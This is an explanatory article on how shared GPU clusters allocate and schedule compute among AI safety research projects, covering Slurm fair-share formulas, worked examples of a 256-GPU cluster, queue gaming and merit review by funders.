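# How shared research clusters divide GPU time among AI safety projects

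## How shared GPU clusters for safety research work

A shared GPU cluster is a group of servers with graphics processing units (GPUs) on which many research projects run their programs. GPUs run neural networks far faster than ordinary processors, but they are expensive, and few university labs or small nonprofits own as many as they need. Much of AI safety research, which studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, takes place in such labs, so several nonprofits and governments offer researchers free time on clusters. When researchers want more time than a cluster has, its operator needs a rule for dividing it. The operator can run an open queue that favors light users, ask experts to judge proposals, reserve blocks of machines for large runs, or give projects budgets that they can trade.

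### GPU-hours, nodes, jobs and schedulers

Operators usually grant and count cluster time in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU held for one hour. A researcher who holds eight GPUs for ten hours uses 80 GPU-hours, even if the program has crashed and the GPUs are idle.

Each server, or node, in a cluster commonly holds four or eight GPUs. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) found that many Australian universities had settled on four per node, while a few mixed sizes from two to eight. Stanford's cluster for its institute for human-centered AI has 40 GPUs in five servers, according to Stanford Computer Science's *HAI Compute Cluster*. Some operators count time in node-hours, which must be multiplied by the number of GPUs per node to get GPU-hours. For example, NERSC, a US Department of Energy computing center, offered AI-for-science projects up to 10,000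 node-hours in 2026 on nodes with four GPUs each, or up to 40,000 GPU-hours.

A GPU-hour also provides more computing on newer hardware. The clusters below mostly use Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, or its successor, the H100. The A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations per second (312 teraFLOP/s) in the number format common in training. The H100's peak is roughly three times that.

To use a cluster, a researcher logs in over the internet and submits a job, which is a program together with a request for a number of GPUs and a maximum running time. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, tells its users in *Getting Started* to run all serious computation on the compute nodes, not on the machine they log in to. A scheduler decides which waiting job starts next and on which nodes. CAIS uses Slurm, an open-source scheduler that also runs some of the largest clusters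 in the world, according to FASRC's *Running Jobs*, a guide to Harvard's research computers. A job that needs 16 GPUs ordinarily cannot start until 16 are free at once.

Dividing a cluster's GPU time takes two decisions, allocation and scheduling. Allocation sets how much time a project may use over some period, such as 10,000 GPU-hours in three months. A committee or an administrator decides this before the project submits any jobs. Scheduling determines whose job starts next, and software decides this many times a day.

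A project with a generous allocation can still wait days for enough GPUs to be free at the same time. An operator can also admit a research group without a fixed budget of hours and let the scheduler divide GPU time by priority. Under the rules in CAIS's *Running jobs*, a job's place in the queue depends on its size, how long it has waited, and how much its group has used compared with other groups, a factor Slurm calls fair-share. Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, also uses fair-share. According to its *Governance & Fairshare*, a lab gets its share as an average over several months, and a large job, or one from a lab with heavy recent use, may not start right away. A researcher planning a year of experiments can accept such delays, but one with a conference deadline in a few days may not be able to.

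### Clusters open to safety researchers

CAIS runs a cluster dedicated to machine learning safety research. In September 2025, CAIS's *Compute Cluster* listed 256 A100 GPUs, free to users, and a support team. An older CAIS application form lists 80 gigabytes of memory per GPU and a data rate of 1,600 gigabits per second between nodes, which is fast enough for one job to span many nodes.

Getting access is harder. A group's principal investigator, the senior researcher who leads it, has to approach CAIS. By September 2025, CAIS took new outside applications only from holders of AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization. The researchers it already supported included professors at Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge and ETH Zurich.

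FAR.AI, a research nonprofit based in Berkeley, has a cluster for its own technical staff. Its job advertisement *Infrastructure Engineer* describes rented H100 servers managed with Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines that fills much of the role Slurm has on other clusters. Outsiders would, in effect, have to work at FAR.AI to use this hardware. FAR.AI's principal supporters include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Their money supports the whole institute, not just the cluster.

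The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that backs work on emerging technologies, is open to a wider range of applicants. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* describes a program that offers eligible projects either a compute budget or access to Foresight's own machines, along with grants and desks at hubs (which it calls "nodes") in San Francisco and Berlin. Individuals, teams and companies may apply, but Foresight strongly prefers people who will work at a hub in person. Protocol Labs, Gigafund, 100 Plus Capital and private donors pay for the program. Foresight Institute's *AI for Safety and Science Nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area*, which announced the hubs, also invited applications for free compute from projects without a grant. The program's most recent call closed on October 31, 2026. Neither FAR.AI nor Foresight gives a number of GPUs in these documents, so the total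 that nonprofits offer is hard to estimate.

An older arrangement tied a cluster to particular labs from the start. In March 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,443,540 over three years for Hofvarpnir Studios to build and maintain a GPU cluster for AI safety research. Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios* lists the users as Jacob Steinhardt's lab and researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, both at Berkeley.

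Public systems are much larger, and safety projects share them with every other field. The British one is the AI Research Resource (AIRR), and the national research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), controls much of the access to it. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes the entry route, through which UK-based researchers from universities, companies and other organizations can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which joins an H100-class GPU to a conventional processor. It can supply about 1.83 million GPU-hours in a fortnight, roughly 21 times as many as 256 GPUs. Zenith, in Cambridge, replaced an older machine called Dawn on this route in October 2026. The government expects to have invested more than £350 million in the two clusters by 2030.

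UKRI lists resistance to adversarial attack among its example topics, so some safety work clearly qualifies. It also asks how a project serves the government's industrial strategy or other policy priorities, which may be hard to show for a study of the inner workings of language models. Larger grants were available when Dawn was still in service. Startup Networks' *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* reposted a call from that time for projects of 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months.

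In the United States, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot pools machines and services from federal agencies, companies and nonprofits. Researchers at US universities, nonprofits and public agencies can apply, as can small businesses with federal grants. Awards last twelve months, according to ALCF's *NAIRR Program*. The current call lists AI safety, reliability, security and privacy as a focus area, alongside cancer treatment and agriculture. Safety had a stronger position in the pilot's first call, which gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", including the testing of AI systems and the interpretability of trained models. The US National Science Foundation had counted more than 800 research projects across all fields by September 2026, when it announced a permanent operations center for the resource.

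### From one GPU to many nodes

The smallest safety projects need about a thousandth of the GPU time that the largest do. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a trained model, often fits on one GPU. A model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An 80-gigabyte A100 has ample room for the model and the internal signals that the researcher wants to record. Tests of finished models can also need little computing power. CAIS lists one such project, a lie detector by Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues that asks a language model a fixed set of unrelated questions after a suspected lie and looks for a pattern in the answers.

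Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller body of data, takes more memory. The usual method needs about 16 bytes per parameter because it stores a correction and some running averages along with the parameter itself. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 112 gigabytes, which is too much for one A100 but fits easily on a node of eight. Some methods need less, such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Pranav Gade and colleagues, whose work also appears on the CAIS list, needed only a few hundred dollars to reduce the rate at which Meta's Llama 2 refused harmful instructions to below 1%. At two dollars per GPU-hour, $300 would buy 150 GPU-hours. Even LoRA can need more than one node for the largest publicly downloadable models, and FAR.AI wants its new engineer to support multi-node LoRA training.

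Pretraining, in which researchers train a model from scratch on a very large amount of text, takes many nodes. Safety researchers need it to study what a model picks up from its data, such as whether leaving out dangerous material keeps the model from learning about it. They cannot easily study this with a finished model, which has already learned from the data its makers chose. Pretraining is also hard to schedule. The GPUs exchange results at every step, so they all have to run at the same time, and when one fails the others usually stop.

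A general academic cluster has to run different kinds of work on the same machines. Empire AI, which serves universities in New York State, lets each researcher run up to 30 jobs at once and have up to 200 in total. It chose those limits to suit both people with many single-GPU experiments and people with a few large training runs.

### How scarce GPU time is

Evidence on academic AI research in general is better than evidence on safety clusters. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* reports an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users, or roughly one for every three, at the Australian universities it covers. Many of those users work in fields that have little need for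 GPUs, so we can't infer wait times from this ratio.

*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes two reviews that the British government commissioned. The consultancy London Economics found that the AI Research Resource (AIRR) had enough capacity for its users in its first phase, but that demand was beginning to reach the limit as the government also gave time to startups. Another consultancy, Technopolis, estimated British demand for AI computing at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and forecast 1.1 trillion by 2031.

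The Technopolis figures are hard to believe. Thirty-three billion hours a year would keep nearly four million H100s running constantly. Technopolis also estimates that national programs meet about 15% of the demand, which would be at least 5 billion hours, but Isambard-AI would provide fewer than 48 million if it ran all year without a break. The forecast for 2031 starts from the same base. British demand is very probably growing, but these figures don't reliably show how fast.

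Shortage also depends on which GPU a researcher wants. A group of universities in the north of England shares a cluster called Bede. In August 2026, demand exceeded capacity on its newer Grace-Hopper nodes, while its old V100 nodes had spare capacity, according to the University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026). A V100 has at most 32 gigabytes of memory, so the spare nodes are suitable for many small experiments but of little use for fine-tuning a large language model.

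The most direct sign of scarcity at the safety clusters is that they turn researchers away. On an older application form, CAIS cited limited capacity as its reason for taking applications primarily from professors, and at one point it accepted none. It later limited new outside access to one funder's grantees. An operator with many spare GPUs would have little reason to do this, although support staff and money also limit how many groups it can take on. In its 2026 *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, Foresight Institute warned that most projects rent their compute, that prices are rising and that access may become unreliable. Foresight was inviting proposals for locally owned hardware, so it had a reason to emphasize these problems.

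AI agents may be adding to the demand for GPUs. These programs, which are built on language models, can write the code for an experiment, launch it and read the results. An agent can keep submitting jobs all night, without a person having to plan and watch each experiment. Foresight already asks applicants to put resources into compute and automated workflows "instead of large team budgets", so money that would have gone to salaries adds to that demand.

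It is unclear how much agents have lengthened the queues on safety clusters. Scheduler records ordinarily show which account submitted a job, but not whether the researcher or an agent using the researcher's account submitted it. An agent's model often runs on the hardware of the company that sells it, in which case only the experiments the agent launches use cluster time. Limits such as Empire AI's 200 jobs per researcher would restrict both agents and people.

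### A cluster with too little time

An invented example makes the rules easier to compare. A cluster has 256 A100s, the size of the CAIS cluster in 2025, arranged as 32 nodes of eight. Over a fortnight of 336 hours, it can provide 256 × 336 = 86,016 GPU-hours. One project wants to pretrain a model on half the cluster for the whole fortnight, and thirty small projects want 2,000 GPU-hours each.

| | GPUs at a time | GPU-hours each | GPU-hours in total |
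|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run | 128 | 43,008 | 43,008 |
| Thirty small projects | up to 8 each | 2,000 | 60,000 |
| Total demand | up to 368 | | 103,008 |
| Capacity | 256 | | 86,016 |

Demand is about 120% of capacity, so 16,992 GPU-hours of requested work cannot fit. A small project that needs 2,000 GPU-hours finishes in 250 hours, or about ten and a half days, if it holds eight GPUs without a break. The typical academic in the 2024 survey could not finish even this project in a fortnight, because four GPUs supply only 1,344 GPU-hours in that time.

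The size of the large request follows from a standard estimate of what training costs:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. To make a prediction for each token, the model uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Using the error to calculate a correction takes about twice as much arithmetic, which brings the total to about six operations per parameter for each token. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 460 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (460 × 10⁹), or 1.93 × 10²², operations.

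GPUs run below their peak speed during training because they spend part of the time waiting for data and for other GPUs. At 40% of peak, a fair assumption for a well-tuned run, an A100 does 0.4 × 312 = 124.8 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the run needs about 155 million GPU-seconds, or 43,002 GPU-hours. On 128 GPUs, it takes 336 hours, or two weeks.

The plan has no slack. If the GPUs reach only 30% of their peak, the run will need about 57,300 GPU-hours and take nearly 19 days. On newer H100s, again at 40% of peak, the same run would need only about 13,600 GPU-hours, but that is still more than the 10,000 that UKRI initially grants on its entry route.

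If the large run gets its full request, 43,008 GPU-hours remain, enough to finish 21 of the thirty small projects. The operator could instead divide those hours evenly, giving each small project about 1,430, and researchers on many of them would still learn something by running fewer variants or repeats. If the small projects get their full requests first, the large run has 26,016 GPU-hours left, about 60% of what it needs. Its researchers could stop early and accept a model trained on much less text. Or they could use fewer GPUs for longer. At the same average rate of GPU use, the model would be ready after 23 days, provided that nobody else had a claim on those GPUs in the second fortnight.

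## The case for open queues with fair-share scheduling

On a cluster with an open queue, anyone with an account can submit a job at any time, without writing a proposal or waiting for a committee to meet. Supporters argue that this costs little to run and lets researchers try an idea on the day they have it. Researchers also don't need to persuade a reviewer that the idea deserves GPU time, which matters because AI safety experts disagree about which lines of work are promising. Fair-share scheduling keeps heavy users from crowding out everyone else.

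Canada's national clusters offer some evidence for this view because they combine an open queue with a yearly competition for larger awards. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025), which runs them with regional partners, received 702 applications in the 2025 competition, and more than 100 volunteer experts helped score them. Researchers who skip the competition can still use whatever GPUs they get through the queue. Many groups match or exceed the competition's minimum request this way, though the Alliance does not separate groups that used GPUs from those that used only ordinary processors, which are easier to get. The minimum GPU request is 25 "reference GPU units" for a year. Based on figures from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, one H100-class GPU is about 12 units, so the minimum is about two such GPUs for a year, or 18,000 GPU-hours, compared with a maximum of 10,000 GPU-hours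 through UKRI's entry route.

With an open queue, researchers also don't have to forecast their GPU needs. Applicants to the Canadian competition struggle to do this, and the Alliance finds that most ask for more than they use. The result of one experiment often determines the next. A researcher who notices strange behavior in a newly released model could not have described the follow-up experiment in last year's proposal, but she can submit it to an open queue that afternoon.

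Fair-share can move a newcomer's job to the front of the queue, but the job still can't start until a GPU is free. A sample status report in the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Job scheduling policies* shows 345 GPU jobs waiting, 127 running and no GPU node idle. Fred Hutch, a cancer research center in Seattle, limits how much each group can use so that some machines stay free and newcomers' jobs can start quickly.

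Someone also has to decide who gets an account. At CAIS, that now depends largely on which grantees a funder chooses, although researchers can run what they like once they have an account.

### First-come queues and how one user fills them

The simplest open queue starts jobs in the order they arrive. Slurm offers this as a basic setting, and it works well while the cluster has spare capacity.

Suppose a researcher on the 256-GPU cluster submits 1,000 versions of an experiment on Monday morning, each needing one GPU for a day. The first 256 start at once, and the rest follow in batches on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Thursday's batch has only 232 jobs, which leaves 24 GPUs free. A colleague who submitted a ten-minute test just after the 1,000 jobs has waited three days for one of those GPUs. The first researcher has broken no rule and may not know that anyone was waiting.

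Under fair-share, the test would start on Tuesday morning, when the first GPUs came free, because the colleague had used no GPU time. She would still lose a day, since fair-share reorders waiting jobs but doesn't usually interrupt running ones.

*The dilemma of setting Slurm parameters*, by Aalto Scientific Computing, which runs a university cluster in Finland, describes the same problem. A user who finds the cluster nearly empty can fill it with jobs that last up to five days. The user's priority then falls, but this doesn't help anyone else until the jobs end. One remedy is to cap the GPU-hours of each user's running jobs, counted as the number of GPUs multiplied by the time the jobs may take. With a cap of 120 GPU-hours, a user could run one five-day job on a single GPU or 30 four-hour, single-GPU jobs at once. Such a cap lets people run long jobs or fill the cluster with short ones, but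 not fill it with long ones.

Simpler caps are also common. Aalborg University in Denmark limited each user to eight GPUs after several people had taken a disproportionate share. That limit would suit the thirty small projects in the example, which never use more than eight at a time, but it would rule out the pretraining run. Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre caps each project instead. Under its *Scheduling policy and limits*, a project's running jobs may not commit more GPU-hours than the project's monthly allocation.

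### How Slurm orders the queue

Most operators combine waiting time with other considerations. SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, a manual page from the company that develops Slurm, gives a job's priority as a weighted sum. Its main terms are:

priority = (w₁ × waiting time) + (w₂ × fair-share) + (w₃ × job size) + (w₄ × service class)

Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and the administrator chooses the weights. By default, the waiting-time factor reaches 1 after a week and the size factor favors larger jobs, but the administrator can change the period or reverse the size preference. Empire AI gives fair-share a weight of 50,000, waiting time 10,000 and job size 5,000, so recent usage affects priority far more than waiting time does.

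Service classes let users choose better treatment for their jobs in exchange for having each hour count as more usage. The University of Chicago's Data Science Institute has three, according to its *Job Scheduling & Priority Policy*. An hour in the ordinary class counts as one hour of usage. An hour in a class whose jobs always run to completion counts as four, and an hour in the class for hands-on development, whose jobs can push ordinary ones off their GPUs, counts as eight. A researcher who uses the last two classes all the time soon ends up at the back of the queue.

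An older manual page, Slurm's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, gives the classic formula for the fair-share factor:

F = 2^(−U/S)

Here S is the fraction of the cluster that the operator has assigned to a project, and U is the project's fraction of recent usage. A project that has run nothing has a factor of 1. One that has used exactly its share has 0.5, and the factor halves again each time usage grows by another full share.

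Slurm discounts past usage with a half-life, which is seven days by default. At that setting, a GPU-hour from a week ago counts half as much as one from today, and one from two weeks ago counts a quarter as much. Slurm discounts the whole cluster's usage in the same way before it calculates each project's fraction.

In the example, 31 projects with equal shares each have S = 1/31. Suppose that the pretraining project accounts for half of recent usage and the thirty small projects split the other half, with a sixtieth each. The factors are:

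- Pretraining project: U/S = (1/2) × 31 = 15.5, so F = 2^(−15.5), or about 0.00002.
- Each small project: U/S = (1/60) × 31 ≈ 0.52, so F = 2^(−0.52), or about 0.70.

The pretraining project cannot close this gap by waiting. With Empire AI's weights, a new job from a small project would start with about 35,000 points from fair-share alone. The pretraining project's next 128-GPU job would get about one point from fair-share, at most 10,000 for waiting, and 2,500 for its size.

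A long run can face this problem halfway through. Canada's general-purpose clusters limit every job to seven days, so the two-week run would have to save a checkpoint and rejoin the queue, where the GPU time it used in the first week would put it at the back.

Recovery is also slow. If the cluster stays full while the pretraining project runs nothing, the project's fraction of recent usage halves every week, and its factor returns to about 0.5, level with the small projects, only after four weeks, when that fraction has fallen from 1/2 to 1/32. Recovery would take eight days with Chicago's two-day half-life and eight weeks with Aalto's 14-day half-life. A short half-life suits researchers who work in bursts, but it also lets a heavy user return to the front of the queue within days. An operator who wants to accommodate occasional large runs should therefore look at the half-life before changing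 anyone's share.

### Fair Tree

The classic formula becomes awkward when accounts sit inside other accounts, such as when a university's share covers several labs and each lab has several members. Slurm combines each person's usage with that of the accounts above them. In the older manual's example, two users each have half of an account with a 10% share of the machine. One has used 25% of the machine and the other has run nothing, yet the idle user's factor is only 0.125. This keeps the account near its share, but users find it hard to see why their priority has fallen.

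Slurm has used a different method, Fair Tree, by default since version 19.05. SchedMD's *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm* explains how it works. At each level of the tree, Slurm computes a value for every account:

LF = S/U

Slurm divides each account's share by its usage, measuring both only against its siblings, the other accounts directly under the same parent. A value above 1 means that the account has used less than its share. Slurm sorts the siblings by this value, then sorts the members of each account in the same way, starting with the highest account, until it has ranked every user on the cluster. The top user gets a fair-share factor of 1, and the factor falls in equal steps down the ranking. If one lab ranks above another, all of its members rank above all of the other lab's members.

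Fair Tree uses only the order of accounts, not the distance between them. With one user per project, the pretraining project in the example would rank last of 31 and have a factor of 1/31, or about 0.03, even if it had used only slightly more than everyone else. Small changes in usage can therefore cause large jumps in the factor. In *Understanding fairshare factor*, Kadlof (2022) asked other Slurm users about a group whose factor switched between 0.9 and 0.2. One replied that this was normal, because the group kept moving above and below a sibling account.

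Waiting time can smooth the jumps in priority between ranks if its weight is high enough. With Empire AI's weights and 31 users, one step in rank is worth about 1,600 points, which a job would earn by waiting 27 hours. An operator who switches from the classic formula without adjusting the weights may get a very different queue.

### Max-min fairness in the 256-GPU example

Fair-share formulas push usage toward a division that economists and computer scientists call max-min fair. To reach it, the operator gives every project equal GPU time until the smallest request is met, then divides the rest equally among projects with unmet requests, and repeats this until the time runs out. No project can then get more unless another with the same amount or less gives some up.

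In the example, dividing the fortnight's 86,016 GPU-hours equally among 31 projects would give each about 2,775. The small projects requested only 2,000 each, so they get the full amount. The pretraining run gets the remaining 26,016, about 60% of its request.

Supporters of fair-share can defend this result fairly well. Thirty projects finish, and the large one still gets 13 times as much GPU time as any of them, an average of 77 GPUs over the fortnight. But the run was designed for 128 GPUs at once. Max-min fairness is based only on GPU-hours, so it doesn't reflect that 60% of a pretraining run may provide much less than 60% of the full run's value.

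The division also treats all 31 projects as having equal claims. An operator who thinks the pretraining run matters more can assign it a larger share, but then someone has to judge how much more it matters, which supporters of open queues had hoped to avoid.

### Several resources, finishing times and changing demand

Scheduling researchers have extended max-min fairness to cases that a count of GPU-hours handles badly, such as clusters where jobs compete for different resources. Reinforcement learning, for example, in which a model learns by trial and error, can need many ordinary processor cores to run simulated environments alongside the GPU.

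Dominant Resource Fairness deals with this by comparing projects on their dominant resource, the one of which each project takes the largest fraction. Suppose the example cluster has 12 processor cores per GPU, or 3,072 in all, and only two projects use it. Each job needs one GPU, plus 4 cores if it belongs to project A or 36 if it belongs to project B. The dominant resource is GPUs for A and cores for B. The rule gives A 192 jobs, which use 75% of the GPUs, and B 64 jobs, which use 75% of the cores. Together they use every GPU and every core. If the operator instead gave both projects the same number of GPUs, the cores would run out at about 76 GPUs each, and around 100 GPUs would be idle.

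Ordinary schedulers can get some of this benefit through the way they charge for jobs. By default, Slurm bills a job for the weighted sum of the resources it uses, but one setting bills it only for the resource with the largest weighted amount on each node. Empire AI treats 12 cores as equivalent to one GPU, so a job with one GPU and 36 cores uses as much of the machine as three ordinary GPU jobs.

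Another difficulty is that equal GPU time doesn't mean equal progress. Eight GPUs on one node usually train a model faster than eight GPUs scattered over several, because they exchange data more quickly. Mahajan, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Themis*, proposed judging fairness by when a project finishes:

ρ = time to finish on the shared cluster / time to finish alone on an equal fraction of it

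A value above 1 means the project would have been better off with its own small cluster. When GPUs come free, Themis offers them to the projects with the highest values. Those projects bid by reporting how much particular GPUs would improve their finishing times, and a central program chooses the winners. Over short periods, Themis gives up some fairness to place jobs where they run well, then corrects the imbalance later.

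In tests on a record of jobs from a production cluster, *Themis* improved fairness by a factor of more than 2.25 over existing schedulers and used the cluster 5% to 250% more efficiently. This wide range suggests the efficiency gain depends heavily on what *Themis* is compared with. A safety cluster with many single-GPU jobs would gain less from better placement.

By this measure, the pretraining run in the example does very well. It would take 217 days on an equal thirty-first of the cluster, about eight GPUs. On the shared cluster, it would finish in about 23 days if it kept getting GPU time at the rate max-min fairness gives it, so ρ is about 0.11. For a small project that holds eight GPUs without a break, ρ is about 1.03. The researchers waiting for their model gain far more from sharing than anyone else does, though they may feel badly treated.

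Demand also changes from week to week. Suppose two labs have equal claims on the 256 GPUs. Lab A could use all of them every week, while Lab B runs nothing for three weeks and wants all of them in the fourth. If the operator applies max-min fairness to each week separately, B gets 128 GPUs in the fourth week and no credit for the share it didn't use in the first three.

A scheduler named Karma tracks such loans. A lab earns credits when others borrow its idle GPUs, and labs with more credits go first when demand is high. The operator also sets what fraction of its share each lab is guaranteed. If that fraction is half, each lab is guaranteed 64 GPUs, and B's credits get it the other 128, so B runs on 192 GPUs in the fourth week. Labs don't sell credits to each other.

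Slurm's fair-share would help Lab B about as much, if Lab A's running jobs ended soon. With a seven-day half-life, B's jobs would go first for about six days, until the two labs' recent usage was equal. Karma's advantage is clearest over a scheduler that keeps no record of past usage.

Karma doesn't solve every problem of changing demand. *Credit Fairness* (2026) compares several rules by their guarantees. Karma never leaves a GPU idle when someone wants it, but users can sometimes gain by misreporting what they need. Karma guarantees that each lab does at least as well as with a private share only if labs can always claim their full share, which would put B back at 128 GPUs. It also doesn't guarantee that a lab will recover what it lent. A newer rule, LendRecoup, does, although users can still gain from some kinds of misreporting.

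### How users game a queue

If needs are fixed and the operator divides time only once, nobody can get more useful hours from max-min fairness by exaggerating. A small project that needs 2,000 GPU-hours gets them anyway. But a research project rarely has a fixed need, and with an agent to write and launch more variants, a team that would have been content with 2,000 hours can easily use 5,000. Splitting one project into several accounts is another way to get more. Both have large effects in the example:

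| | Each small project gets | The pretraining run gets |
|---|---|---|
| Small projects ask for 2,000 GPU-hours each | 2,000 | 26,016 |
| Small projects ask for 5,000 each | 2,775 | 2,775 |
| Small projects ask for 5,000 each, and the pretraining team uses ten accounts | 2,150 | 21,504 |

The pretraining run gets 60% of its request only because the small teams request only 2,000 hours each. If they all request more, the run gets about 6%. Its researchers could then raise their total almost eightfold by registering as ten projects, which would reduce every other team's share.

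The main defense against inflated requests is to count all the resources assigned to a job against the researcher's priority, whether or not the job uses them. Slurm does this, so a researcher who asks for eight GPUs and needs two loses priority four times as fast as necessary. Researchers can still run experiments of little value, but doing so moves their later jobs back in the queue.

Operators have also closed some narrower loopholes. Empire AI automatically reserves 12 cores with every GPU, partly to stop users from requesting a GPU with no cores to keep their recorded usage low. Canada's national clusters have some nodes for jobs that fill whole machines, and the Alliance treats it as abuse to request extra processors just to qualify for them. On three of its clusters, a normal account can have at most 1,000 jobs running or waiting. Chicago limits how many jobs a user can submit and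 how much priority they can build up while waiting.

Researchers who exaggerate a job's running time usually wait longer for it to start. In the Canadian sample, whole-node GPU jobs of three hours or less could run on 156 nodes, while those that needed up to seven days could run on only 13. Short jobs can also fill gaps while a larger job waits for its GPUs. This gives researchers a good reason to set honest time limits and to split long jobs into shorter ones with checkpoints.

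It is harder to stop users from splitting work across accounts with a formula alone. Arizona State University's *Slurm Fairshare Score* describes a factor that halves for every 10,000 core-hour equivalents a person has recently used. Someone who has used 20,000 has a factor of 0.25. If two people split that work equally, each has a factor of 0.5, and if four people do, each has 0.71. Operators usually address this by placing all of a lab's accounts under one parent with a fixed share, so that new accounts divide the lab's share without enlarging it. They still have to check that two labs are really separate, which takes some staff time even on a cluster without reviewers.

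### Should people, projects or institutions hold the shares?

If each person holds a share, as at Arizona State, a newcomer starts with no past usage counted against them, but a lab with twenty members has twenty times the claim of someone working alone. If an operator also gave agents their own accounts, researchers could in effect gain more shares by creating more agents.

Canada's national clusters assign shares to projects rather than to individual users. All projects without a competition award have equal targets, and a job's priority against other groups' jobs depends only on how much its own group has used. A second fair-share calculation then ranks members within the group. A student's jobs can therefore wait longer because of a colleague's heavy use, but the two can discuss it, which strangers on a large cluster rarely do.

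Empire AI's shares belong to its ten member institutions. It first experimented with having them take turns. Harrison's *Institutional allocations and job scheduling/preemption* describes a system that gave one institution at a time priority for a week on 6 of the cluster's 13 nodes. A researcher whose institution had just missed its turn could wait more than two months for the next. Empire AI ended the turns in September 2025 and moved all its queues to fair-share. It still limits each institution to 96 of the cluster's 192 GPUs at a time, so the 128-GPU run in the example could not start there.

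Institutional shares make sense when the institutions own the cluster together. They would suit a charitable safety cluster poorly, because a lone researcher at one university could get the same share as fifty at another, and an independent researcher might get none. The best default is probably to give shares to labs or independent projects, with a second fair-share calculation among the members of each. CAIS already admits groups through a principal investigator, so it could give shares to those groups.

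Operators can also choose to set unequal shares. The University of Alberta's *PAICE Allocations and compute scheduling* describes three Canadian AI clusters that divide shares by researchers' standing. Holders of a national AI chair and their equivalents get 45%, faculty affiliated with the national AI institutes 40%, other AI faculty 10%, and faculty who apply AI to other fields 5%. Projects within a tier share equally, so a project in the top tier has a larger share than one in the lowest tier unless the top tier has at least nine times as many projects.

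Fair-share scheduling can carry out a committee's allocation decisions. According to *Webinar 2025 What exactly is a Resource Allocation Competition (RAC) Compute Award?* (2025), from the Ontario computing consortium SHARCNET, a GPU award in Canada's national competition becomes a target share in the scheduler. The winners still queue with everyone else, but their jobs have higher priority until their usage catches up with the award. In New Zealand, NeSI's *What Is an Allocation?* says that a project that has used up its compute allocation can keep submitting jobs at a lower priority until the allocation's end date.

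## The case for merit review of proposals

Under merit review, experts read proposals and decide how much GPU time each project should get. Supporters argue that when a cluster cannot run everything, its time should go to the work that experts in the field expect to be most valuable. Fair-share scheduling does not take into account what a project is for, so a lab that repeats a well-known result has the same claim on the cluster as one whose experiment could show that a widely used safety method fails.

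Writing a proposal also forces researchers to plan. Schmidt Sciences warns applicants for its safety grants against vague methods and asks for concrete experiments, analyses and baselines. Anyone who proposes a new benchmark has to argue credibly that it measures what it is supposed to. Applicants also have to explain what they would learn if the project failed, and a team that can't do so has found a weakness in its experiment before using any GPU time.

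Reviewers can also catch technical mistakes. The estimate for the example's pretraining run depends on the GPUs reaching 40% of their peak speed, and a reviewer who has trained large models would ask for a test result to support that. Technical staff at the Digital Research Alliance of Canada check how efficiently each applicant's program runs and how much it speeds up with more processors, and look for groups that need help with their code. In an open queue, an inefficient job may run for days before anyone notices.

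Merit review also lets a funder steer research toward particular questions, while the operator of an open queue can steer only by choosing who gets an account. In its 2026 call, Schmidt sought work on why models learn goals that fail in unfamiliar conditions, on better ways to measure and change what models learn, and on the oversight of systems with superhuman abilities. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, asked for ways to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and ways to design systems that don't attempt them.

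### Judging importance or feasibility

The case for merit review assumes that reviewers judge how much a project matters. On general research clusters, they often judge only whether it is likely to work.

ACCESS, a program that gives US researchers time on supercomputers and other systems, takes this approach with most large projects. If another funder has already reviewed the grant behind a project, ACCESS reviewers don't reassess the project's intellectual merit. They ask whether the methods suit the question, whether the planned computations are necessary and sufficient to answer it, and whether the project will use the machines efficiently. They also check that the request is in proportion to the grant and that the team has enough people to do the work.

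Canada has moved in the same direction. In the 2025 national competition, the score depended partly on a project's scientific excellence. For the next one, under the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC application guide*, reviewers are to base their assessment of feasibility on what the research will do and deliver, "and not on why it is important". Research methods count for 70% of the score, and resource management and computational expertise for the rest.

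A computing panel that disregards a project's importance avoids repeating a research council's work, and applicants don't have to justify the same project twice. But such a panel has no reason to prefer a study of deceptive models to an equally well-planned study of catalysts. The Canadian committees are also organized by broad discipline, so a safety proposal would probably go to computer sciences and mathematics, where the reviewers may not know the subject well. Merit review is therefore most useful to safety research when a safety funder conducts it.

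### How safety funders choose

Schmidt Sciences has reviewed proposals, while CAIS has provided computing. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced funding for 27 projects, averaging about $370,000 each, along with offers of computing support from CAIS and access to OpenAI's models. When CAIS later limited new outside applications to Schmidt's safety grantees, Schmidt's reviewers were in effect also choosing who could join the cluster.

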